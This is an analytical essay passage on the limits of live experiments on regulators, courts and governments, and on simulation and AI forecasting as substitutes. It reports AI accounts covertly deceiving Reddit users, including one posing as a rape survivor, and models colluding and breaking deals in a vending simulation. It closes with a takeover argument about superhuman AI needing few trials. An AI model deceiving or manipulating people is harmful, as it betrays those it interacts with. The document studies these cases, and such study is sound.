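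Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then avoided the problem with averages by asking the same people to judge both the policies and the experiment. *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* reports that many of the 1,955 participants disapproved of experiments comparing two policies they accepted. *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize* (Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis, 2023) disputes how widely this applies. Some people do seem to object to experiments as such, but how many appears to depend on the scenario and on how researchers ask.

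The Reddit case cannot settle the question because people would probably object to an AI posing as a rape survivor even outside an experiment. The moderators complained about that deception, but they also wrote that people did not visit the forum "to be experimented upon". The surveys described experiments openly to people who were not in them. Someone who learns months later that a stranger has been testing them may react much more strongly than the survey respondents did.

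### Tests that leave no case report

Well-known cases show that people sometimes react strongly to a test, but not how often. If experimenters run N tests, people discover a share *d* of them, and a share *r* of the discoveries become public, then

public cases = N × d × r

Three public cases could come from 3,000 tests of which 0.1 percent became public, or from 6 tests of which half did. Someone planning a trial cannot tell which is true from the number of cases alone, and the two possibilities have very different implications for the plan.

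The cases that become public are also unusual, since academics normally reveal their own experiments. The Zurich researchers told the moderators, and the Minnesota researchers publicized a paper. Readers of *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, argued about what would have happened otherwise. One thought the developers would have banned a private individual who sent such patches, and the ban would not have made the news. Another replied that if the sender had kept quiet, most likely nobody would have spotted the patches. Neither outcome would have left a public record for researchers to count.

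People can also block a trial without recognizing it as one. Reddit had apparently removed about 20 of the 34 Zurich accounts while users were still silent, since the moderators listed 13 as still active. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Yet according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment.

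Organizations that run tests themselves can directly measure how often people detect them. Some companies send their employees fake phishing emails, which imitate messages designed to steal passwords. Because these companies know how many emails they sent, they can calculate the share that employees reported. That figure applies to one kind of message in one workplace, where employees may expect such tests. Nobody has a similar count of all the attempts to test a public forum or a legislature.

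## Regulators, courts and governments as one-of-a-kind subjects

A public authority usually knows from the start who is testing it, because license applications and lawsuits name whoever filed them, whereas strangers on a forum may never find out. The authority can then judge each new application in light of earlier ones.

### Why authorities are hard to experiment on

An experimenter who fails with one authority has few others to try, since even fifty states are too few for most experiments on state policy. Authorities also keep records, often because the law requires it, so a new official can read what an applicant promised before that official joined.

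Authorities in different countries also confer with one another. Facebook announced plans for a digital currency in June 2019, and by October a working group of the G7, a forum of seven large economies, had published a joint report on the risks of such currencies. Facebook could no longer treat its approaches to the French and Japanese authorities as independent trials, since both had helped write the same report.

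An authority's decisions also constrain its later ones. If a regulator lets one bank skip a check, other banks will ask for the same treatment, and the regulator will need a reason to refuse them. It may turn down a harmless request because of the requests that would follow. An applicant refused for this reason learns little about whether the officials liked the proposal.

### What a court ruling settles

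A court ruling affects later cases, unlike a failed software test. Under the doctrine of *precedent*, courts generally follow earlier decisions on the same legal question, and lower courts must follow the courts above them. Someone who brings a weak case just to learn what the judges think may get a ruling that applies to thousands of people who had no part in it.

The loser of a lawsuit can usually appeal, but cannot bring the same claim against the same opponent again. Lawyers call this rule *res judicata*, Latin for "a matter decided". The US Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981). A judge had dismissed seven lawsuits that accused department stores of fixing prices. The plaintiffs in five of them appealed, while those in the other two filed new suits. The Supreme Court then decided an unrelated case in a way that undermined the judge's reasoning,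 and the plaintiffs who had appealed could continue their lawsuits. Those who had filed new suits were permanently barred, even though the ruling against them rested on a view of the law that the court had since rejected.

Under a related rule, a party that loses on an issue in one lawsuit can be barred from contesting it again against a new opponent. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a regulator had already proved in court that a company had misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court held that shareholders could rely on that finding in their own lawsuit.

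Precedent can also help litigants who choose cases carefully. Lawyers for the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, first challenged segregation in graduate and law schools, where states often offered Black students nothing comparable to what white students had. They won important cases in 1938 and 1950, and used those rulings in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in public schools in 1954. The lawyers could learn from repeated attempts, but the process took 16 years, and a loss at any stage would have made the next case harder.

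A court's decision is not always final. A judge may dismiss a badly drafted claim "without prejudice", which allows the plaintiff to correct and refile it, and a legislature can change a law after a court has interpreted it. Judges also sometimes overrule their predecessors, though *Brown* came 58 years after the Supreme Court had upheld segregation.

### Facebook's Libra

Facebook planned Libra as a *stablecoin*, a digital token designed to hold a steady value. A Swiss-based association of companies would manage it, and a reserve of several national currencies would back it. Central banks worried that a private currency with Facebook's billions of potential users could rival their own. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left the project within four months.

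The association then revised the plan repeatedly. In 2020 it proposed coins each tied to a single national currency, and renamed the project Diem. According to Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*, the association first sought approval in Switzerland, then moved to the United States in 2021 to focus on a dollar coin. It also banned anonymous transactions.

Officials seem to have liked Diem's design. In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, Levey (2022) wrote that a senior regulator had called it the best-designed stablecoin project the US government had seen. But he also wrote that talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project "could not move ahead". Levey had an interest in praising the design, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the regulators' opposition. Cryptonewz (2022) reported that the association sold its technology in January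 2022 to Silvergate, a California bank, for $132 million in shares and $50 million in cash.

The Diem Association could change the coin, its name and the country it operated from, but it couldn't present the project to officials who had never heard of it. In October 2021 Facebook began a small pilot of its digital wallet, Novi, in the United States and Guatemala, using another company's stablecoin. That month five Democratic senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, calling for an end to Novi and Diem, according to The Block's report *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto payment network to Silvergate*.

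Regulators might have blocked the coin even if Facebook had proposed the dollar version first, because many of them objected to the company's size and reputation. In that case, the 2019 launch did less damage than it seems, and further redesigns would not have helped. Congress passed a law in 2025 that lets licensed companies issue stablecoins, but it requires a large public company outside finance to get unanimous approval from a committee of senior financial officials. A company like Facebook therefore still faces an obstacle that a bank does not.

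### The British mini-budget of 2022

The British mini-budget was a policy, not an experiment, but its reversal shows how much a government can undo when it tries. On September 23, 2022, Prime Minister Liz Truss's new government announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, financed by borrowing, without publishing the usual independent forecast. Three days later, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Government bond prices also fell, partly because pension funds were forced to sell, and on September 28 the Bank of England began buying bonds.

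Truss dismissed her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, on October 14, and his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled almost all the tax cuts three days later. The measures had lasted 24 days, and most had never taken effect. Some of the financial damage was reversible. By the end of October the pound and long-term government borrowing costs were close to their levels before the announcement, and by January the Bank had sold all £19.3 billion of the bonds it had bought.

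Other consequences outlasted the policy. The average rate on a new two-year fixed mortgage rose from 4.74 percent on the day of the mini-budget to 6.65 percent on October 20, three days after the reversal, and people who took out loans that week were committed to paying it. Interest rates were rising around the world that autumn, so the mini-budget caused only part of the increase. Pension funds that had sold bonds at the lowest prices could not reclaim their losses. Truss announced her resignation on October 20, and her party's support in opinion polls did not recover before it lost the 2024 election. Cancelling the tax cuts was a new intervention with its own effects, as Rittel and Webber would have predicted, and one effect was to confirm that the government had lost control of events.

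The episode also did not settle the argument about its cause. Truss later blamed the pension funds' use of borrowed money and the Bank's failure to prepare for it, while her critics blame the unfunded tax cuts. Both probably mattered, but nobody can rerun that September with better-prepared pension funds. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring an independent forecast for any large package of tax or spending measures, so a later government could not legally make the same announcement in the same way.

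### A draft bill that leaked

A draft law is much easier to withdraw than a budget, especially if few people have seen it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. The news site Politico published the draft on October 16.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the leaked bill the government could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the companies checking models for safety could certify themselves, and that the bill never allowed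 the government to set standards for them.

Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite the section on state laws and was open to discussing the thresholds (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wording on state laws had been too broad and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

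Anthropic could revise every clause of the draft, but people would remember what it had been willing to propose. Mowshowitz argued that offering such a draft as a starting point implied that Anthropic would accept an even weaker compromise. Legislators who want a weaker law can now point to the leaked version, and safety advocates have a reason to be more suspicious of the next one. Still, the failure did fairly little damage, because no law had passed and Anthropic got detailed criticism within a weekend.

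Openly published drafts carry less of this risk. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of their own AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on the draft in July. People expect sponsors to revise a discussion draft, so criticism at that stage embarrasses the sponsors less. Legislatures also hold consultations and committee hearings partly to get such reactions before a decision becomes hard to reverse.

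### Regulatory sandboxes

Some regulators have set up schemes for live trials. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a new product on real customers for a limited time under the regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Because the regulator has agreed to the test in advance, it has no deception to punish. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes it as a way to test products in a live market with safeguards for customers.

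The scheme received 146 applications in roughly its first year and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. The Financial Conduct Authority reported that about 90 percent of the firms that completed testing in the first group then moved towards a wider launch. This rate is not directly comparable with the far lower success rate of most A/B tests, because the regulator had turned away about two-thirds of the applicants, and moving towards a launch is easier than succeeding after one.

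Researchers disagree about whether taking part in a regulatory sandbox helps a company. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after they entered and were more likely to survive. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, matched participants with similar start-ups outside the scheme. The participants did better than the others, but they did no better after entering than before, which suggests that the regulator had picked stronger companies. With at most 46 participants, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Researchers could not assign companies to the sandbox at random in either study. Money raised is also an incomplete measure, since it doesn't show whether customers were harmed or whether the regulator later wrote better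 rules.

Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. This may be because companies can copy what the regulator has already accepted. For example, the regulator once agreed that a crowdfunding site could use short online tutorials and quizzes to check that investors understood the risks, and later sites could expect the same answer.

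The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox for AI systems or join one. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the amended text, a company agrees a plan with the authority and receives a report at the end. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act, so failure costs it less, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

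Few companies have been able to use these terms so far. When EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) identifies Spain as the pioneer, with 12 high-risk AI systems admitted in 2025. An update to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2, 2027. On December 4, 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, including procedures for ending tests that fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

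Even a well-run sandbox handles only dozens of trials a year, because officials have to supervise each one. Sandboxes are also meant to teach the regulator, which may then change its rules, so a company may learn what officials want this year and, through its own trial, change what they want next year. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act's openness to continual experiment makes its rules less stable.

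### Expiry dates and pilot regions

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A failed law then ends without a repeal vote unless its supporters can win a majority to keep it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired this way in 2004.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have set a similar limit by overriding state laws on AI development for only three years. It would also have extended a 2015 cybersecurity law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Congress had given that law ten years, so a temporary measure would have lasted nearly twenty. An expiry date also doesn't provide a comparison, because no state can show how its own rules would have worked while the federal government overrides them. After three years, Congress would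 have less evidence about the alternatives than if it had left the states alone.

Pilot regions provide a comparison. China opened carbon markets in seven cities and provinces from 2013, with different rules in each, and began national trading in 2021. A government can close a regional pilot without disturbing the rest of the country, but people may respond differently to a policy they expect to end. If a region cuts business taxes for two years, few companies will build a factory there in response, though more might if the cut were permanent. Interference is also likely, since businesses may move in from neighboring regions.

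### One jurisdiction after another

A company or campaign can also try its plan in one city or country, correct the mistakes, and move to the next. Each approval gives the next authority some evidence that the plan is safe, and the applicant arrives better prepared. But the authorities and the plan's opponents also learn from earlier attempts.

In 2014, when officials in Portland, Oregon, tried to catch Uber drivers operating without permission, the ride-hailing company used software called Greyball to identify the officials and show them a false version of its app. *The New York Times* revealed this in March 2017. That September, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license, partly because of how the company had explained its use of Greyball. A tactic that had helped Uber in Portland thus counted against it in London.

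The British government had a similar experience with the community charge, or poll tax, a flat-rate local tax that it introduced in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. Ministers had a year to learn from Scotland but made few changes. Campaigners in Scotland organized mass refusal to pay, and opponents in England and Wales copied them. The government announced the tax's abolition in 1991.

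A simple calculation shows how much this shared learning can matter. Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance of approval in each of ten countries, and the decisions are independent. The chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent. If instead each refusal makes the next authority warier and cuts the chance of approval by a third, the chance falls from 20 percent to 13.3, then 8.9 and so on, and the chance of at least one approval is only 47 percent. Adding more countries would barely raise it. If the applicant learns more from each refusal than the authorities do, the chance of approval could rise with each attempt.

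Which of these happens depends partly on what the authorities share. EU countries must report each year on what they have learned from their AI sandboxes, which helps later authorities, but Marcelin warns that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. Regulators also copy one another's successes. By 2021 there were 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann and colleagues. None of this helps when a plan needs one particular approval. Diem could move from Switzerland to the United States, but no other country could authorize it to issue a dollar coin to Americans.

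### Forgetting and second chances

Authorities are often more forgiving than these cases suggest. London refused Uber a license in 2017 and 2019, and each time a magistrate granted one after the company had changed its practices. Members of Congress reintroduce failed bills every two years. Elections replace ministers, officials retire, and their successors may be glad to reverse earlier decisions. The American government was much friendlier to stablecoin companies in 2025 than it had been to Diem in 2021.

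These second chances usually come with conditions. Uber's first new license lasted 15 months and required regular reports, so the company was under closer scrutiny than before its first failure. Personnel changes can also remove an applicant's allies and any informal promises they made. Policy regret measures the loss from an early mistake, which an applicant who looks only at the latest decision may not notice.

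Time is the tighter limit. If new people take over an authority every four years and it in effect starts afresh, an applicant gets five attempts in twenty years. A plan with a 20 percent chance of success each time then has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a plan with a 1 percent chance each time has about a 5 percent chance. Institutional forgetting therefore helps applicants whose proposals are already fairly good, but does little for those who need hundreds of attempts to find a proposal that works.

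## Simulation and past data as substitutes for live trials

An applicant who can approach an authority only five times in twenty years could first try hundreds of proposals on a simulation of it. The simulated officials start each run with the same memories, so earlier attempts do not affect later ones, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. This practice helps only if the simulated officials respond much as the real ones would.

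### Simulated respondents and average effects

Researchers who use a language model in place of survey respondents usually give it a short description of a person, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and ask it to answer as that person would. To simulate an experiment, they repeat this for many descriptions, adding one message to the prompt for half of them and another for the rest. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect. Researchers can also show both messages to the same simulated person, and so see both outcomes in Holland's notation.

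In the best-known early test, the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on 105,165 Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used a slightly different set of 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended, so memorization cannot explain the result. But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley.

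An experimenter who planned a live trial around such a prediction would recruit too few people. Suppose a message shifts answers by 0.1 standard deviations, but the simulation predicts 0.2. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, the trial needs 1,600 people per version, but the experimenter would recruit only 400 and have a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect. An experimenter who knew about the bias could halve the prediction.

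The correlation of 0.85 is also calculated across very different experiments, so a forecaster can achieve much of it by telling strong treatments from weak ones. Choosing the best of several similar messages is harder. The *Nature* paper also covers 15 *megastudies*, which compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower in the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

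### Digital twins of individuals

A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. In a widely quoted early result, the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

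The 85 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many survey questions have one popular answer. The table gives results from a revised version of the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows each score divided by the participants' own consistency, the same adjustment used for the 85 percent figure.

| Method | Answers matched | Relative to participants' own consistency |
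|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Simulations based on people's demographics predicted their answers barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. The interviews improved the predictions, and combined with survey answers they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

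Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could, for example, share a sum with a stranger or keep it. No version of the simulation predicted their choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. This is a serious limitation for planning a live trial, since most such plans depend on what people will do and not only on their opinions.

In a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, among 1,784 people. Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746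 when given only people's demographics and 0.734 when given no information about them. Random answers scored 0.629.

The twins were somewhat better at predicting how people differ. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with their twins' answers. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in their early version, but had calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by giving everyone the most common answer to each question.

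The twins' average answers were off by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying about 10 real people. Adding more twins would not reduce the twins' error, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The two studies' results differ partly because Park and colleagues mostly tested long-standing attitudes on subjects close to those in the interviews, while Peng and colleagues used new material on topics such as privacy and luxury goods. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. An applicant's new proposal is more like the new material than like a standard survey. Few officials would sit for a two-hour interview to help applicants simulate them, though some have left a long record of speeches and decisions.

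### Groups that react to one another

Predicting how a group will react also requires knowing how its members affect one another. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 simulated people in a virtual town for two days and checked whether news of a Valentine's Day party spread among them. Over that time, the share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 17 to 74 percent. But the study tested whether the behavior was believable, and believable behavior may still differ from what people in a real town would do.

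*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists more ambitious later simulations, including one of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and another of countries' diplomatic positions. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that in longer simulations, agents may become more alike over time and may replay real events from their training data.

Even accurate simulations of individuals can give the wrong answer for a crowd. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot without any encouragement, one will join after seeing 1 rioter, one after seeing 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see 1 rioter needs to see 2 instead, the riot stops with the first person. A simulator that was exactly right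 about 99 people and slightly wrong about the other could therefore predict 100 rioters when there would be only one.

Real crowds are rarely so finely balanced, and an experimenter could check whether a particular crowd is by simulating many slightly different versions of it. But if the outcomes varied widely, the experimenter would learn only that the result was hard to predict, as the hits were in the Music Lab experiment.

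### Estimates from past behavior

Unlike simulations, records of past behavior show what people actually did, but those people seldom received their treatment at random. Suppose a platform shows an advertisement for running shoes to people who have been looking at running shoes. Of those who see it, 3 percent buy a pair, compared with 1 percent of those who don't, so the advertisement appears to have tripled sales. But 2.5 percent of those who saw it would have bought a pair anyway, so the real increase, known as the *lift*, is 20 percent.

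Analysts try to correct for this by comparing people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) checked such corrections against 663 large randomized experiments at Facebook. Facebook had withheld the advertisement from a random control group in each experiment, so the researchers knew the real lift. They then tried to estimate it without the control group, from more than 5,000 facts about each user. One method matched users who were equally likely to see the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also predicted what each user would have done. The table shows the median lift across campaigns.

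| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These errors are large enough to reverse a decision. An advertiser that needs a 10 percent lift in purchases to cover its costs would cancel the typical campaign based on the experiment's result, but expand it based on either estimate. Few advertisers have data as detailed as Facebook's, so most would find it even harder to correct for who saw the advertisement.

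Past experiments are a better guide than past behavior alone. In later work, the same three researchers trained a model on the results of many advertising experiments and used it to predict the results of other campaigns, with much smaller errors. This works because Facebook has run many experiments on similar campaigns, but nobody has a comparable archive of attempts to launch a global currency.

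### A simulated shop and a real one

Businesses run by AI have provided a comparison between simulation and live trading. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It researches products, emails suppliers and sets prices, while a second AI carries out physical tasks such as restocking. Andon Labs, which created the test, later released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and each model's score is its average over five simulated years. Collecting the same data from a real machine would take five years, and customers would remember what happened in earlier years.

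Agents can do well in such simulations. In a contest between three models in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished the simulated year with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents in a simulation of 20 machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and four did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules.

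Anthropic and Andon Labs also set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money in its first phase, when customers persuaded the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, to sell tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

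It is unclear how much of the improvement came from any one change. Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and had no second shop as a control. The customers changed too. Anthropic says it helped that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Simulated customers would have kept pressing for them unless their designers had programmed them to lose interest.

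Real customers also tried things that the designer of a simulation would be unlikely to include. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its AI manager were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius that a vote on the manager's name had made a member of staff the chief executive. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

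The simulated and real shops had different models, goods and customers, so their profits are not directly comparable. But running the real shop exposed weaknesses that developers can now add to a simulation. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described turning the operating histories of such businesses into repeatable tests. Those histories record how customers responded to what the original agent did, so if a new agent charges a different price, the test still relies on a guess about who would have bought.

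### Forecasting real events

Instead of simulating individual people, an experimenter could also ask an AI system for the probability of a result. AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best humans. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters in a tournament on the website Metaculus with a team of ten professionals. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

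The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because the professionals answered the same new questions as the AI systems.

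Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were mostly copying. On some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price, so this weakness is not specific to AI. But an applicant with a secret proposal has no market price to start from.

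Someone deciding whether to act also needs to know what would happen *if* they did. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

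Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose applicants with lawyers are refused more often than those without, because people with weak cases are more likely to hire a lawyer. A forecaster would be right to expect more refusals among applicants with lawyers, but an applicant who dismissed a lawyer for that reason would do worse. The applicant needs a causal forecast, which compares the same case with and without a lawyer.

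Researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, to study causal forecasts. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with a real government. Alexander argues that even if the real world is harder to forecast than the game, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but checking it would require causal answers from the real world.

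### Checking a simulator

Researchers can measure a simulator's accuracy only in cases where the outcome is already known, and these are the cases where they need a simulator least. If the simulator is a language model, its training data may also include those outcomes. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* recommended early on that researchers test models only on experiments whose data had not been used in training, but noted that this was hard to guarantee.

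Peng and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested whether twins tend to keep a preselected option, as people often do. The twins strongly preferred the preselected option in a classic, widely published version of the experiment, but not in a new version. A researcher who had tried only the classic version would have concluded that the twins behaved like people.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in forecasting error when models merely pretended not to know the outcome. Researchers can avoid the problem by using unpublished experiments, as the *Nature* paper did, or questions about future events, as Metaculus does. Models have done well on both kinds of test, so their success does not come only from memory.

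Even a clean test covers only questions like those in it. Most of the experiments GPT-4 predicted well showed Americans a text and asked for their reaction within minutes. That success supports using the model on similar texts, but it is much weaker support for predicting how a central bank will respond to a new kind of money after consulting other central banks for a year. Forecasters on Metaculus also have almost no influence on the events they predict, whereas an applicant's plan is meant to change the outcome.

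### Fewer plans to try

Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the number of live trials needed by screening out bad plans. In the earlier example of 100 ideas, 10 really worked. Suppose a simulator approves 80 percent of the good ideas and 30 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 8 good ideas and 27 bad ones, so the share of ideas that work rises from 10 to 23 percent. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, an applicant with five attempts has a 73 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 41 percent without the simulator. For a company running A/B tests, the false-positive risk would fall from 22 percent to about 10 percent.

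Few researchers propose relying on simulations alone. Bickley suggests using them alongside small pilot studies, and notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* considers simulated responses unreliable as replacements for people, and examines ways to use a model's predictions inside real experiments instead. Predictions that explain some of the differences between participants would let researchers detect smaller effects, as last year's unemployment rates did in the fifty-state example. They would also reduce the number of participants needed, by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual responses. At the twins' average correlation of 0.20, an experiment would need 4 percent fewer people, but at 0.7 it would need about half as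 many.

Screening helps much less when good plans are rare. If only 1 plan in 1,000 would work, about 1 in 375 of the plans the same simulator approves would work, and five attempts would almost certainly all fail. For 20 percent of approved plans to work, the simulator would have to reject 99.7 percent of the bad plans while still approving 80 percent of the good ones. Researchers have not measured that kind of accuracy for any simulated government or regulator.

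The surviving plans may also share a flaw. If a simulator doesn't model officials in different countries talking to each other, every plan that depends on their not talking will pass. The applicant's five attempts are then not independent and may all fail for the same reason. More simulator runs would not reveal the omission, but the first refusal might, if the authority explained it.

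## Whether a highly capable AI would need repeated live trials

An applicant with five attempts needs each one to count, and an AI far more capable than today's might plan so well that it needed only one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, make the case for this in its online supplement, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

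They accept that waiting for results slows down even a very fast thinker. In their analogy, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1 hour 12 minutes, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. In general, if a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

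1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an applicant spends 90 percent of the time on drafting and 10 percent waiting for officials to reply, even instant drafting makes the process only ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking can also shorten the wait for experimental results. A good enough reasoner may find the answer in existing data or think of a faster test. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests and use extra thought to untangle the results. It can build better experimental equipment. Sometimes it can take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is right.

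Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their main example. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the sun bends starlight as Einstein had predicted, but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe the theory, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for the eclipse test at eight years, which is correct only if one counts from a preliminary version of the theory from 1911. That version strengthens their argument, because it predicted half the correct bending and Einstein fixed the error by reasoning before anyone had measured the effect.

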